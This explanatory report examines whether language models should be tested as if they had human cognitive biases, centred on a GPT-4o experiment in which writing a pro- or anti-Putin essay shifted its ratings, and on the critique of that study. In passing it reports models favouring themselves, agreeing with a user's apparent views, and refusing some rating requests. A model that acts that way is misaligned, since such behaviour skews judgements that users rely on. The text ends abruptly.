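# Should language models be evaluated as if they had human cognitive biases?

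## What a cognitive bias is, and how a language model comes to a judgement

Large language models are programs that generate text, and people now use them to make judgements, such as marking essays, ranking job applicants, or assessing how strong an argument is. Psychologists have long studied cognitive biases, which are errors that human judgement tends to make in a consistent direction. Because language models learn from text that humans wrote, researchers have begun to give them the psychologists' tests, and some of the results resemble those from humans. People disagree about whether an evaluator should then treat a model as if it had the human bias, partly because "as if" can mean several different things.

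The running example is an experiment from *Kernels of Selfhood*, in which Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o, a chat model made by OpenAI, write an essay for or against Vladimir Putin. They then announced an unrelated task, told the model not to base its answers on the essay, and asked it to rate Putin as a leader. The model rated him more favourably after writing a favourable essay than after writing a hostile one. It had received no new facts about Putin in between. Everything in the essay came from the model, which could have written the opposite essay just as fluently.

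### How a chat model produces a rating

A language model takes a text and calculates, for every token in its vocabulary, the probability that it comes next. A token is usually a word or part of a word. A program picks one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. A three-hundred-word answer takes at least three hundred such steps. When a chat model rates a politician "3 out of 7", the 3 is chosen in the same way.

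At each step, the model uses the text in its context window, which holds everything in the conversation so far: the instructions, the person's questions, and the model's own earlier answers. Beyond that, it has only its parameters, the many numbers, fixed in training, that determine its probabilities. Some chat products have a "memory" feature that adds notes from past conversations to the window, but Lehr and colleagues switched it off. When GPT-4o rated Putin, the essay was still in the window, a few lines above the question. An instruction to disregard the essay adds a sentence to the window without removing the essay.

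A language model receives a chat as a single document. Markers divide the document into user turns, which normally hold what the person wrote, and assistant turns, which normally hold what the model wrote. An experimenter with access to the programming interface can often place an essay from another source in an assistant turn. If the essay praises Putin, the model computes its next word from a document in which the assistant appears to have praised him, although the model generated none of the praise. Nobody can do the equivalent to a human participant, who will generally know whether he wrote an essay. The ability to insert an essay in this way matters a good deal for telling apart the explanations of the Putin result.

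Training sets the probabilities in two broad stages. In the first, the developer runs the model over a huge body of mostly human text and adjusts the parameters to make the word that came next more probable. The model learns facts and grammar this way, and also how people tend to continue what they have started. For example, an author who has praised someone for five paragraphs rarely condemns him in the sixth. In the second stage, human raters, or other models used in their place, compare alternative answers to the same request, and the developer trains the model to make answers like the preferred ones more probable. This turns a program that continues any document into one that answers questions as an assistant would. It also brings in the raters' tastes, which may include a preference for answers that are internally consistent or that agree with the person asking.

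The picking of words involves chance, which is why the same question can get different answers on repeated runs. The model gives each candidate word *i* a score *z*ᵢ, and the program converts scores to probabilities by the formula

*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ/*T*) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ/*T*),

where *T*, the temperature, is a setting that the operator chooses. Suppose, with invented numbers, that at *T* = 1 a model gives the rating 2 a probability of 20%, 3 a probability of 50% and 4 a probability of 30%. Ask a hundred times in a hundred new conversations and about fifty answers will be 3, thirty will be 4 and twenty will be 2. Halving the temperature raises the share of 3s to about 66%. Close to zero the program picks the likeliest word nearly every time, though even then answers from a commercial service can vary, because tiny rounding differences in the computation sometimes tip a close call.

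A model's responses can also drift over longer periods. In pilot runs, Lehr and colleagues noticed that GPT-4o's style of response varied by day and by account, and that it judged Putin more harshly on some accounts for no visible reason. They therefore ran a favourable, a hostile and a neutral essay as a set, always on the same account and the same day.

An evaluator can therefore learn very little from a single rating. Suppose that a favourable essay in the context window changes the invented probabilities above to 10%, 40% and 50%, which raises the average rating from 3.1 to 3.4. If an evaluator compared one run with the essay to one run without it, the rating with the essay would still be lower a fifth of the time and the same more than a third of the time. The essay changes the distribution of answers, which the evaluator can see only by repeating the runs.

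### Bias as departure from a norm

A cognitive bias is a systematic departure of judgement from a stated norm. "Systematic" means that a model's ratings lean to one side of the right value, rather than scattering around it like the noise just described. The norm has to come from outside the judgements themselves. It may be probability theory, under which two things can never be more likely to happen together than either is alone. Anyone who rates "a flood caused by an earthquake" as more probable than "a flood" has therefore made an error, however common floods are. The norm may also be consistency across equivalent questions. A treatment that 90% of patients survive is the same as one that kills 10% of them, so a judge who approves it under one description and rejects it under the other has departed from the norm, whether or not the treatment is a good one.

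No formula gives a correct rating for Vladimir Putin, so the norm has to be consistency. A judge with the same knowledge should give the same answer to the same question, on average, whether or not it has just done a writing exercise that the questioner asked it to disregard. That norm seems reasonable, but it is a choice, and the details of a test can weaken it. A judge that finds new evidence while writing has good reason to change its answer. If the questioner has revealed which answer they would prefer, a shift towards that answer may be an attempt to oblige them rather than an error.

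The definition also does not specify a cause. Two judges can depart from the same norm in the same direction for different reasons. In this report, a consistency shift is therefore any change in a model's stated judgement towards what it earlier wrote or chose, whatever the reason.

### How people come to believe what they have said

The human findings behind the Putin test go back to an experiment at Stanford. In *Cognitive Consequences of Forced Compliance*, Festinger and Carlsmith (1959) gave male students an hour of deliberately dull work. The students spent half an hour loading spools onto a tray and emptying it again, then half an hour giving square pegs a quarter turn at a time. The experimenter then pretended that the study was over. He claimed to some of the students that his usual assistant had failed to appear, and offered them either $1 or $20 to tell the next participant, who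 was actually a student hired by the researchers, that the tasks were fun. A control group did the same work and told nobody anything. Afterwards, an interviewer who did not know which group each student belonged to asked the students to rate the tasks from −5 to +5.

| Condition (20 students each) | How enjoyable were the tasks? | Would you take part in a similar study? |
|---|---|---|
| Control | −0.45 | −0.62 |
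| Paid $1 | +1.35 | +1.20 |
| Paid $20 | −0.05 | −0.25 |

The smaller payment produced the larger change in attitude, contrary to what one might expect. Students paid $1 rated the tasks clearly higher than the control group did, while students paid $20 rated them about the same as the control group. The $1 group's enjoyment ratings differed significantly from those of both other groups, by the usual statistical threshold. Willingness to take part again followed the same pattern, but neither difference was significant.

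Festinger explained the result with the theory of cognitive dissonance. As *A General Model of Dissonance Reduction* summarizes it, people feel discomfort when they perceive two related cognitions to be in conflict, and the discomfort motivates them to restore agreement. The student knows that the work was dull and that he called it fun. He can't take back what he said, so it is easier to change his opinion. The payment matters because it gives him a reason for having said it. Festinger and Carlsmith wrote the size of the dissonance as a function of *D*/(*D* + *C*), where *D* is the sum of the cognitions that clash with the statement and *C* is the sum of those that fit it. Twenty dollars makes *C* large and the fraction small, while one dollar, which is barely enough to get the student to speak, leaves the fraction near its maximum and the pressure to change his opinion at its greatest.

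Festinger and Carlsmith also checked whether the students paid $1 had argued harder and so persuaded themselves. They had secretly recorded the conversations, and independent raters found the $20 group slightly more persuasive, if anything. A weakness of the study is that they dropped eleven students, seven of them from the $1 condition, for reasons such as suspicion, refusing the money, or telling the woman the truth. People who balk at praising a dull task may well be those who found it dullest, in which case dropping them raised the $1 group's average rating of the task.

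Daryl Bem's rival account, self-perception theory, involves no inner conflict or discomfort. Bem proposed that people often learn their own attitudes as an onlooker would, by observing what they do and in what circumstances. An onlooker who hears a man praise a task will suppose that he means it if he was paid $1, but that he wanted the money if he was paid $20. The student draws the same inference about himself. The two theories are hard to tell apart by behaviour alone because they often make the same predictions in the standard experiments, as Matyas, Cunningham and colleagues (2026) point out in *Stabilising Generative Models of Attitude Change*. One paper, *Dissonance and self-perception*, tried to settle the dispute by applying dissonance theory where people act against their attitude and self-perception theory where they act broadly in line with it.

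Perceived free choice matters in both theories, but for different reasons. For Festinger, an order works like a large payment. It is a reason consistent with the behaviour, so it adds to *C* and reduces the dissonance. For Bem, an order fully explains the behaviour, so the behaviour is not evidence of the person's attitude. Experiments from the 1960s and 1970s seemed to confirm that choice matters. *Decision freedom as a determinant of the role of incentive magnitude* (1967) found that the effect of payment depended on whether people could still refuse once they knew the amount. When they learned it only after committing, larger payments produced more attitude change. *Attitude Change and Attitude Attribution*, an experiment with 108 women and another dull task, found the dissonance pattern only among those who had a choice about misleading the next participant, and only when doing so had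 unpleasant consequences. Researchers gradually switched from varying the payment to varying the choice, usually asking people to write an essay against their own view. Lehr and colleagues adapted this form of the induced-compliance test for GPT-4o.

The largest trial of that test weakens the claim about choice. *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance* (Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues, 2024) reports results from 39 laboratories, with 3,822 students in the main analysis. Most of the laboratories asked students to write essays in favour of higher tuition fees. Students who were told they could decline felt freer than those who were simply instructed to write (6.5 against 4.4 on a nine-point scale), but the two groups' attitudes to the policy afterwards were no different (a difference of −0.03 standard deviations). Students who had argued for the policy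 did, however, favour it somewhat more than students who had written about something else, by 0.26 standard deviations.

Neither theory fits the data on feelings very well. Students who argued against their own view reported more discomfort than the others, which self-perception theory does not predict. But the students who felt worst changed their attitudes least, whereas in Festinger's theory discomfort causes the change. Vaidis and colleagues also could not rule out simple self-persuasion, in which people spend five minutes listing reasons for a policy and find some of them good.

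Critics replied that the students in the low-choice group had still felt moderately free, so the study had compared some choice with more choice. Sleegers, van Leeuwen and colleagues (2024), in *When Replication Fails*, answered that nine earlier studies had reported even more perceived freedom in their low-choice groups and had still claimed support for the theory. They agreed that one failed replication does not refute dissonance theory. The human pattern against which a model would be compared is therefore unsettled. A small effect of writing the essay appears well supported, but the effect of free choice, which textbooks treat as the mark of dissonance, may not exist.

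### What "as if" can mean

Evaluating a model as if it had a human bias can mean using the human literature as a checklist. Psychologists have worked out what to vary, what to hold fixed and what to measure, and an evaluator can borrow their designs without assuming anything in particular about how the model works inside. Running the tests takes some computing time. If the model's answers don't shift the way people's do, the evaluator crosses that bias off the list. However, the checklist won't include errors that no human makes.

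It can also mean assuming, until shown otherwise, that a model will make the same errors as people, in the same direction and under the same conditions. This prediction can be wrong, and it requires the evaluator to choose which human pattern to use. An evaluator who relied on the older literature would expect little or no shift when a model is ordered to write, while one who relied on Vaidis and colleagues would expect a small shift whether or not the model had a choice.

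Or it can mean explaining the model's errors by the human mechanism. On this reading, the ratings changed because something in the model works as dissonance does in people, or because the model infers an attitude from its own behaviour. Bem's theory applies to a model more easily than Festinger's, since the model can read its earlier behaviour in the context window and the theory doesn't require discomfort. It does require a self for the inference to be about. Lehr and colleagues partly adopt this kind of explanation when they refer to a functional analogue of selfhood, but they deny that their results show consciousness, and they leave open how closely the model's behaviour reflects the mechanism in people.

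A person can accept the checklist without accepting the default or the explanation. They can test every new model for consistency shifts while expecting most of them to differ from human ones, and while thinking that any shift they find is caused only by the influence of nearby text. A person can also accept the default without the explanation, because a model might copy human errors faithfully from human writing without sharing any of the processes that first produced them.

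Simulations by Matyas and colleagues show that a matching result is weak evidence about mechanism. They used Gemma 2, a Google language model, to play participants in the dull-task experiment, and before each action they asked it a series of questions based on the theory being simulated. In the dissonance version, the model looked for conflicts among the character's attitudes, beliefs and behaviour, recorded discomfort if it found a serious one, and chose a way to resolve it. The version for Bem's theory used three questions in which the character reflected on itself. After much tuning by hand, both versions reproduced the human shift, and so did a third that limited the conflict to threats to the character's view of itself as moral or competent. The model showed no shift without any of these questions.

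## The case for testing models with the methods used on people

Lehr and colleagues accept that when a model's results match people's, the match does not show what mechanism produced it. They still argue for giving models psychologists' tests, and most of their argument would hold even if the mechanism were nothing like the human one.

The case begins with the training text. Earlier researchers had found racial and gender stereotypes in the statistics of ordinary prose, and a model that learns from that prose can pick them up. Lehr and colleagues suggest that models may pick up habits of judgement in the same way, including the habit of bringing one's opinions into line with one's conduct. If so, a model would not need to evolve a human drive, because it could learn to reproduce the behaviour of people who have it. That weakens the sceptics' argument that AI systems will not develop human-like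 drives because they never faced the evolutionary pressures that produced them in people. *Influence of solution efficiency and valence of instruction*, which compared people with GPT-4 and GPT-4o on whether they solve problems by adding things or by removing them, mentions that the people who label and rate text for training also introduce patterns of their own.

On this view, the behaviour matters whether or not the model feels any discomfort. Suppose an employer has a model write a flattering summary of an applicant and then asks it for a score. If writing the summary raises the score, the employer may hire the wrong person. Lehr founded a company, Cangrade, that uses machine learning to help employers make such decisions. Banaji has raised the same worry about courts that might use such systems to help decide guilt.

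Nobody can yet determine a model's judgement of Putin by inspecting its parameters, and OpenAI publishes little about how it trains its models. Banaji told the Association for Psychological Science, for *Mahzarin Banaji Is Probing the Black Box of LLMs*, that she expected such a system to be as hard to understand as a human being. Psychologists cannot see a person's attitudes either, so they change one feature of a situation, hold the others fixed, and watch what people do. They have also learned not to rely on asking people directly. Banaji, who has studied implicit bias for 45 years, recalls in Harvard Gazette's *Can AI be as irrational as we are?* (2025) that she asked ChatGPT what its implicit biases were. It answered, "I am a white male." A month later, it answered the same question with several paragraphs deploring bias. She compares this to a parent scolding a child for pointing out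 a fat old man. The child stops saying it but may go on thinking it. Two answers a month apart are poor evidence of a hidden belief, since chance or an update to the model could explain the change, but they illustrate why an evaluator would not want to measure a model's bias by asking about it.

Researchers call this programme machine psychology. *Using cognitive psychology to understand GPT-3* (Binz and Schulz, 2023) was an early example, testing a predecessor of GPT-4o, and *Machine Psychology* (Hagendorff and colleagues, 2023) set out the general approach. Banaji and Lehr have since extended it. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji, 2025) reported that four models strongly favoured themselves across five studies with about 20,000 queries. *Like humans, language models demonstrate face-to-character biases* (Lehr, Lothe and Banaji) tested in 13 experiments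 whether models infer character from photographs of faces, and found that GPT-4o reliably did so for competence and trustworthiness. The essay experiment is the programme's boldest result because it is the one from which the researchers draw a conclusion about a self.

### The essay experiment

Lehr and colleagues posted the study as a preprint in January 2025 and published it in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* that May. The term in the title changed from "cognitive consistency" to "cognitive dissonance" in the published version, which ties the result more closely to Festinger's theory. The preprint gives the prompts and the figures in full.

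In the first study, the experimenters told GPT-4o that they were preparing materials for future research and wanted an essay of about 600 words that presented Putin as either a good or a bad leader. They said it could "freely choose" which, but that they already had a few essays of one kind and needed more of the other. Psychologists say much the same to people. In *Dissonance reduction as emotion regulation*, for instance, researchers told participants that enough people had already argued against a proposition and asked them to "freely write" in its favour. The experimenters collected 50 favourable essays from GPT-4o, 50 hostile ones and, as a control, 50 on the normal distribution (the bell curve).

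Before asking for ratings, the experimenters told GPT-4o to disregard the essay and give its "true perceptions" of Putin. This was meant to address the worry that GPT-4o might take the request for a favourable essay as a sign that they liked Putin, and give ratings that would please them. They then asked it to rate, from 1 to 7, how good a leader Putin is, how good he is for Russia, how effective his economic policies have been, and how visionary he is. They put each question in its own branch of the conversation so that no rating could influence another.

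GPT-4o rated Putin's leadership at 4.7 on average after a favourable essay, 3.9 after the control essay and 3.2 after a hostile one. The averages for his effect on Russia were 4.6, 3.0 and 2.4. Ratings on the question about vision changed least. A hostile essay lowered them, but a favourable one did not clearly raise them.

GPT-4o occasionally described Putin as between "slightly" and "somewhat" bad, which is 2.5 on the scale, but scored him 3.5. Lehr and colleagues had not planned for this. They recorded the number and the wording separately and used the average of the two in their main analysis. This choice affects one of the results below.

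The second study had 900 runs, 150 in each of six conditions. Half repeated the offer of a choice. In the other half the experimenters told GPT-4o that it "must" write a pro-Putin or anti-Putin essay, and ended with "I insist". Subtracting the average rating after a hostile essay from the average after a favourable one gives the size of the shift in points:

| Question (scale of 1 to 7) | Shift when ordered to write | Shift when offered a choice | Added by choice |
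|---|---|---|---|
| Overall leadership | 0.98 | 1.46 | 0.47 |
| Good or bad for Russia | 1.53 | 2.08 | 0.55 |
| Economic effectiveness | 0.94 | 1.25 | 0.31 |
| Vision | 0.71 | 0.77 | 0.06 |

Averaged over the four questions, an order to write one essay rather than the other moved the rating by about one point. Offering a choice made the shift about a third larger, so most of the shift did not depend on having a choice.

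### What the effect sizes measure

Lehr and colleagues report their results mainly as Cohen's *d*, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of scores within a group:

*d* = (*M*₁ − *M*₂) / *s*.

For the leadership ratings after a choice, the averages differ by 1.46 points and the spread *s* is about 0.49 points, so *d* is about 2.9. For the four questions combined, the difference between favourable and hostile essays was *d* = 3.23 when GPT-4o was told which essay to write and *d* = 4.18 when it had a nominal choice. Psychologists conventionally call a *d* of 0.8 large. Lehr and colleagues describe their effects as enormous and say that research on people does not produce effects of this size.

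The comparison with people is misleading because *s* measures a different thing in each case. In a human experiment, it reflects how much people disagree with one another, and it is large because some students like a policy and others detest it. In this experiment, it reflects how much one model's answers vary when the same prompt is repeated, and they vary little. If a sample of people had moved by the same 1.46 points with an *s* of 1.5, *d* would have been about 1.

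In a small pilot study, GPT-4o rated how good Putin was for Russia. Its ratings shifted by 2.4 points after an order and 2.9 points after a choice, an increase of about a fifth. But *d* rose from 5.9 to 18.8, which Lehr and colleagues attribute partly to the ratings after a choice being almost identical from run to run. In another pilot, on the Egyptian president Abdel Fattah El-Sisi, all 15 runs in one condition gave a 5 and all the corresponding control runs gave a 4, so the spread was zero and *d* could not be calculated.

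The shift in points is a better guide, and it is still large. Lehr told the Harvard Gazette that people's views of a public figure do not usually move that far after 600 words, which is surely right. Vaidis and colleagues found a small shift in students. So GPT-4o probably shifts more than people do, though we can't tell how many times more by comparing the two values of *d*.

A similar caution applies to statistical significance. The 150 runs in a condition all used the same prompt, so they resemble 150 interviews with one person who forgets each interview before the next. They show very precisely how GPT-4o responded to that wording, but not how much its response would vary with other ways of offering a choice or giving an order.

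The effect of choice was less even than the overall figures suggest. After favourable essays, ratings were higher with a choice than without one by *d* = 0.98. After hostile essays they were lower by only *d* = 0.25, and that difference was not significant on GPT-4o's numeric ratings alone (*P* = 0.07). Lehr and colleagues attribute the asymmetry to GPT-4o rating Putin slightly higher whenever it was offered a choice, even after an essay on the normal distribution. This would exaggerate the effect of choice after favourable essays and hide part of it after hostile ones. Compared with the matching control group, choice raised the combined rating by 0.29 standard deviations after a favourable essay and lowered it by 0.27 after a hostile one, and both results are significant.

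That correction is reasonable, but it relies on a difference of about 0.1 between the two control groups, which, judging by the reported averages, could be due to chance. The effect also varies between questions. Relative to the controls, choice amplified the shift after both favourable and hostile essays when the question was about Putin's overall leadership. It did so only after favourable essays for his effect on Russia, and only after hostile ones for his economic policies. It had no detectable effect for his vision.

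### The argument from choice to selfhood

Lehr did not expect choice to matter. In *ChatGPT mimics human cognitive dissonance in psychological experiments, study finds* (Dolan, 2025), he said he had predicted a shift simply because favourable text in the context window makes further favourable text more probable. He and his colleagues almost left the choice condition out of the early pilots because it seemed too far-fetched.

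Lehr and colleagues concede that the essay's tone carrying over into GPT-4o's ratings could explain the whole of the first study. In the second study, however, the context window contains a favourable essay whether GPT-4o chose to write it or was told to. If the tone were only carrying over, it should have affected the ratings equally in both cases, and it did not. They add that every major theory of the effect in people assumes a self who made the choice, whose attitude is at stake, and about whom the choice is informative. They conclude that GPT-4o has "some functional analog to the human sense of self", at least as a reference point for processing information.

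They considered in detail one rival explanation, that GPT-4o might have written better essays when it had a choice and that the better essays had more influence. To check, they had Claude 3.5, a model made by Anthropic, rate all 600 essays about Putin on how highly the author seemed to think of Putin, how positively the essay portrayed him, how clear it was, and how satisfying a reader who already agreed would find it. They had meant to ask how persuasive each essay was, but Claude refused to call pro-Putin essays persuasive.

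Favourable essays scored slightly higher for favourability when GPT-4o had a choice, at 6.41 against 6.28 on the seven-point scale. But adjusting for all four essay ratings barely reduced the effect of choice on GPT-4o's judgement of Putin, from 0.56 to 0.53 standard deviations.

This makes a large difference in quality unlikely, but it does not show that the essays had the same effect on GPT-4o. Claude reduced each essay to four numbers, and its clarity ratings were nearly all close to 7, which leaves little room for differences to appear. GPT-4o computed its rating from every word of the essay. A more direct check would be to swap the essays, placing those from the choice condition under the order to write and the others under the offer of a choice. If the larger shift moved with the essays, something in their text would be causing it. If it stayed with the offer of a choice, differences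 between the essays would not explain it.

Lehr and colleagues deny that GPT-4o is conscious and think its behaviour most likely reflects "a kind of emergent mimicry". They write that even if GPT-4o walks and talks like a duck, we should not automatically conclude that it is one. Lehr also told Dolan that the mechanism is unknown, and hard to study when OpenAI discloses so little.

### Does the conclusion follow?

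The argument's weak point is its claim that context would have the same influence with or without a choice. That is true if the essay's tone is the only influence, but the request is also in the context window, and the two requests differ in several sentences, including "I insist". Cummins, Elson and Hussey (2025) object in *Cognitive dissonance in large language models is neither cognitive nor dissonant* that any effect in a language model works through its context window, and that small differences in wording often change a model's answers a great deal.

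These particular words would also matter for a fairly natural reason. In human writing, praise that someone volunteered predicts what he will say next better than praise he was ordered to produce. A program that had learned this from millions of documents would rate Putin higher after praising him by choice than after praising him on orders. Daniel Bem attributed the same inference to an onlooker, and the program could make it about any document's author without treating that author as itself.

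Some of the pilot studies fit this explanation well. In one pair, GPT-4o rated the Chinese leader Xi Jinping. In the first, the shift was 2.2 points after an order and 2.35 after a choice, so choice made little difference. In the second, the experimenters added a step between the essay and the rating, in which GPT-4o had to confirm whether it had chosen freely. Choice now had a clear effect, with a shift of 1.95 points after a choice and 1.0 after an order. Because the shift after a choice had not grown, the added step seems to have worked mainly by making GPT-4o discount an essay it had written under orders. This evidence is suggestive at most, since there were only 20 runs per condition and the second pilot also encouraged half-point answers.

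The instruction to disregard the essay may have worked similarly. The shift was about 15% larger when GPT-4o had a choice than when it didn't in a pilot of 80 runs without the instruction, and about 58% larger in a pilot of 120 runs with it. Lehr and colleagues think that an order to praise Putin leads GPT-4o to infer that the experimenters admire him, and that telling it to disregard the essay removes this distortion and reveals the model's "true" attitude. The result fits equally well with GPT-4o disregarding an essay more readily when the essay was plainly someone else's idea.

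A third pilot is harder to reconcile with the idea that GPT-4o shifted further because it believed it had chosen. The researchers ran it through OpenAI's programming interface instead of the ChatGPT website, and in some branches they asked GPT-4o whether it had had a choice. In the choice condition, it frequently answered that it had not. Lehr and colleagues reasonably expected such denials to weaken the effect. Yet the shift after a choice was about 73% larger than the shift after a command, whether or not they asked the question. They did not report separate results for the runs in which GPT-4o denied having a choice, which would be a useful comparison. If the effect is equally strong in those runs, the wording of the request causes it, even when GPT-4o denies having had a choice.

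The argument also depends on people behaving as the textbooks describe, but Vaidis and colleagues found that choice made no difference. GPT-4o fits neither pattern, because it shifted a great deal without a choice and more with one. Lehr and colleagues acknowledge that the large shift without choice is atypical of people, and suggest that a simple effect of context may be operating alongside the human-like effect. If the context effect is equally strong in both conditions, it would account for about three quarters of the total shift, based on their figures.

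If choice matters little in people, the remaining quarter makes GPT-4o resemble the textbook account more than it resembles people. Lehr told the Harvard Gazette that dissonance is not known to be embedded in language in the way that group stereotypes are, and that "Nothing in the literature says this should be happening." But psychologists have been publishing descriptions of this experiment, with its stock phrases about free choice and its expected result, since the 1960s, and much of that writing is probably in GPT-4o's training data. The pattern could have come from these descriptions as well as from the conduct of people who show the effect.

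If all these alternatives fail, and GPT-4o's ratings do depend on a record of who decided what in the conversation, that record would be a minimal analogue of a self. A chess program also keeps track of which pieces are its own and whose move it is. Lehr and colleagues sometimes claim about this much, as when they describe the self as a point of reference. But they make a larger claim when they write of a "motivational drive toward cognitive consistency". Such a drive should produce more than a shifted rating. For example, the model might make an extra effort to remove an inconsistency when it has other means of doing so. Neither study gave GPT-4o such an opportunity.

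### Other wordings, other leaders, later models

Lehr and colleagues ran twelve pilots before settling on their final prompts and, to their credit, reported them all. The essay shifted the ratings in every pilot, but the effect of choice was less consistent. It appeared only after hostile essays in the first two pilots, and only after favourable ones in the pilot on El-Sisi. Two pilots on Putin's leadership style showed no clear effect of choice. They write that the effect required "some experimental finesse to elicit". They registered the second study's design before collecting its data, so their result with the final wording is unlikely to be luck. But they had picked that wording because it produced the effect, and an evaluator who words the choice differently may not see it.

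The Harvard Gazette reports that replications on Xi and El-Sisi confirmed the result. The preprint's work on these two leaders consists of three pilots with 10 to 20 runs per condition. All three support the effect of the essay. The effect of choice did not appear in the first pilot on Xi but did in the other two, which both added a step where GPT-4o confirmed whether it had chosen.

GPT-4o also refused more often through the programming interface than on the website, where refusals were rare. Through the interface, it often refused to rate Putin after the control essay, and in the control runs with an order, it refused every time to rate his leadership or his effect on Russia. Lehr and colleagues guess that instructions added on the website made the model less likely to refuse, and they ran the main studies there for that reason. Their results therefore describe GPT-4o together with whatever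 instructions OpenAI was adding at the time, which outsiders could not see or hold fixed.

The runs date from October and November 2024, and developers have since changed both their models and their training methods. Lehr told Dolan it was still an open question how consistently the result would replicate, under what conditions, and whether it was specific to GPT-4o. Cummins and colleagues re-ran the first study three times and found the effect of the essay each time, but they did not vary whether the model was offered a choice. The later experiments on self-preference and on faces covered four models each, but they concern other biases. Lehr and colleagues have made their prompts, transcripts and data public, so anyone with access to a current model can repeat the comparison. It would be better to use a few dozen phrasings of the order and the offer instead of one of each.

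## The case that these results are effects of context, not human-like biases

In August 2025, three months after publishing Lehr and colleagues' study, the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published a short critique of it by Cummins and colleagues. They accept that GPT-4o's ratings changed, but argue that one can explain the change without either cognition or dissonance. They support this with an argument about what it means to explain a model's behaviour by its context, and an experiment on whether it matters who wrote the essay. Other critics go further and argue that psychological tests don't measure what they were designed to measure when given to a language model.

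### What it means to explain a result by context

Lehr and colleagues treated context as one possible explanation among others. They used "context window effect" to mean only the carry-over of the essay's tone, and they took the influence of choice as evidence that this carry-over was not the only cause.

Cummins and colleagues answer that the context window cannot be a rival hypothesis because it is part of how the model works. Apart from chance, GPT-4o's ratings could differ between conditions only because the text in the window differed, including the wording of the request. Ruling out the carry-over of tone would therefore still leave context as the cause. On their account, a functional self answers the separate question of why this particular text has this effect.

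They are right about this, but the argument has less force against Lehr and colleagues than it first appears. If a context effect is any influence of text in the context window on later output, then every difference between two prompts is a context effect, whether or not it resembles a human bias. A neuroscientist could truthfully say that one of Festinger's students changed his opinion because of activity in his neurons, and no psychologist would take that as an objection to dissonance theory. To show that a model's shift is unlike a human bias, a critic has to find out which texts do and don't cause it, and compare that pattern with the one in people.

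The later work on self-preference shows that a result can be both an effect of context and a human-like bias. According to the Association for Psychological Science, Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji found that models on public websites paired words such as "peace" with their own names and words such as "war" with a competitor's. The preference disappeared when the researchers used the programming interface, and returned when they added a line from the website version telling the model which model it was. When they gave a model a false identity, it favoured the model it had been told it was. So a single line of context determines whether the preference appears and which model it favours. The researchers call the preference human-like because it is still for whatever the model identifies as itself.

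The part of the conceptual objection that remains concerns the burden of proof. Cummins and colleagues cite research in which trivial changes to a prompt's layout or wording greatly changed a model's answers. They say that Lehr and colleagues offer no evidence that the effect of choice is any different. This worry is serious because the study by Lehr and colleagues used only one wording for the choice and one for the order.

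Even so, arbitrary sensitivity to wording does not predict the result that Lehr and colleagues obtained. If changing the request changed the ratings at random, the shift might have grown or shrunk after favourable essays, and likewise after hostile ones. Only one of those four combinations, growth in both, matches the textbook account of choice. A one-in-four chance result is not very surprising, particularly after twelve pilots in which the experimenters were adjusting the wording. The result is therefore modest evidence that GPT-4o responds to the meaning of being offered a choice. It is little evidence of why that meaning matters, because praise that someone volunteers is also a better guide to what they will say next than praise they were told to give.

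### Whether it matters who wrote the essay

In the published version of their study, Lehr and colleagues wrote that GPT-4o was more persuaded by the act of choosing to write the essay. Cummins and colleagues object that this requires the model to distinguish text it generated from text the user provided. They argue that the model doesn't make this distinction, because all text enters the same context window and influences the output regardless of who wrote it.

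To illustrate this, they repeated the first essay study three times, using the original prompts. In each version the essay either praised or condemned Putin, and either GPT-4o wrote it or the experimenters supplied it in the user's message. They ran the first version on the ChatGPT website and the second through the API. In the third, they put the whole exchange into a single block of text, which labelled the essay as written by the model or by the user. GPT-4o rated Putin higher after an essay praising him than after one condemning him in every condition of all three versions.

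The experiment shows that an essay can shift a model's ratings even if the model did not write it, so the first study on its own is not good evidence of dissonance. However, Lehr and colleagues based their claim about selfhood on the second study.

Cummins and colleagues also write that the shift occurred "independent of its author". This could mean that the shift occurred under both authors, as their results show, or it could make the stronger claim that the shift was equally large under both. Suppose, with invented numbers, that GPT-4o's own essays moved its ratings by 2 points and the user's essays moved them by 1.2. The essay would have an effect whoever wrote it, but authorship would account for 0.8 points of the larger shift. Assessing the stronger claim requires a test of whether that 0.8-point difference is distinguishable from zero. The critique reports neither the sizes of the shifts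 nor such a test in its text, though it shows the average ratings in bar charts and the underlying data are public.

The claim that a model cannot tell its own text from the user's is too strong. The context window also contains the markers that separate user turns from assistant turns, and a model that learned to treat the two kinds of turn differently would be responding to context in the way Cummins and colleagues describe. An experiment would have to test whether GPT-4o does this for essays.

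Similar shifts might also have different causes. A user who supplies a 600-word essay praising Putin may seem to admire him, so the model could be rating him higher to agree with the user. That explanation is weaker when the user only asked the model to write the essay and then told it to disregard the essay. People can also be persuaded by an essay that someone else wrote. Psychologists compare that effect with the effect of writing one, and have never taken the first as proof that writing has no effect of its own.

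Cummins and colleagues also did not vary whether GPT-4o had a choice, so their experiment does not test the main finding of the second study. Their only argument against that finding is the general point about sensitivity to prompts. A more direct test would give the model an essay by a third person and say either that the writer volunteered or that he wrote under orders. If the writer's freedom increased the shift as much as GPT-4o's own choice did, the effect of choice would not depend on the model treating the essay as its own.

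### The reply

Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025) deny in *Reply to Cummins et al* that they treated GPT-4o as a person. They write that they had clearly said that GPT-4o mimics human dissonance and that their results do not indicate sentience. They also say they have new data that "invalidate" their critics' evidentiary claim. The reply's abstract does not describe these data.

The point about sentience is fair, but it does not answer the objection. Cummins and colleagues disputed the claim that GPT-4o has an analogue of selfhood, which a person can make while denying that the model feels anything. The reply's subtitle calls GPT's dissonance "alarmingly humanlike", so the reply can still be read as making the more ambitious claim.

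The critics' evidence concerns authorship, so new data could counter it by showing that GPT-4o shifts further after its own essay than after an identical essay from the user. That would establish that authorship matters, but not that a drive towards consistency is the reason. It also wouldn't show whether the model was responding to having generated the text or only to a label saying that it had. If the two shifts were equal, Lehr and colleagues would need to explain why a self that is sensitive to choice is not sensitive to authorship.

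### Tests that the model may have read about

A participant in a psychology experiment usually doesn't know what the experimenter expects, but a language model may have been trained on descriptions of the experiment. In *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, Bose (2026) designed tests to separate a model's ordinary behaviour from its knowledge of famous experiments.

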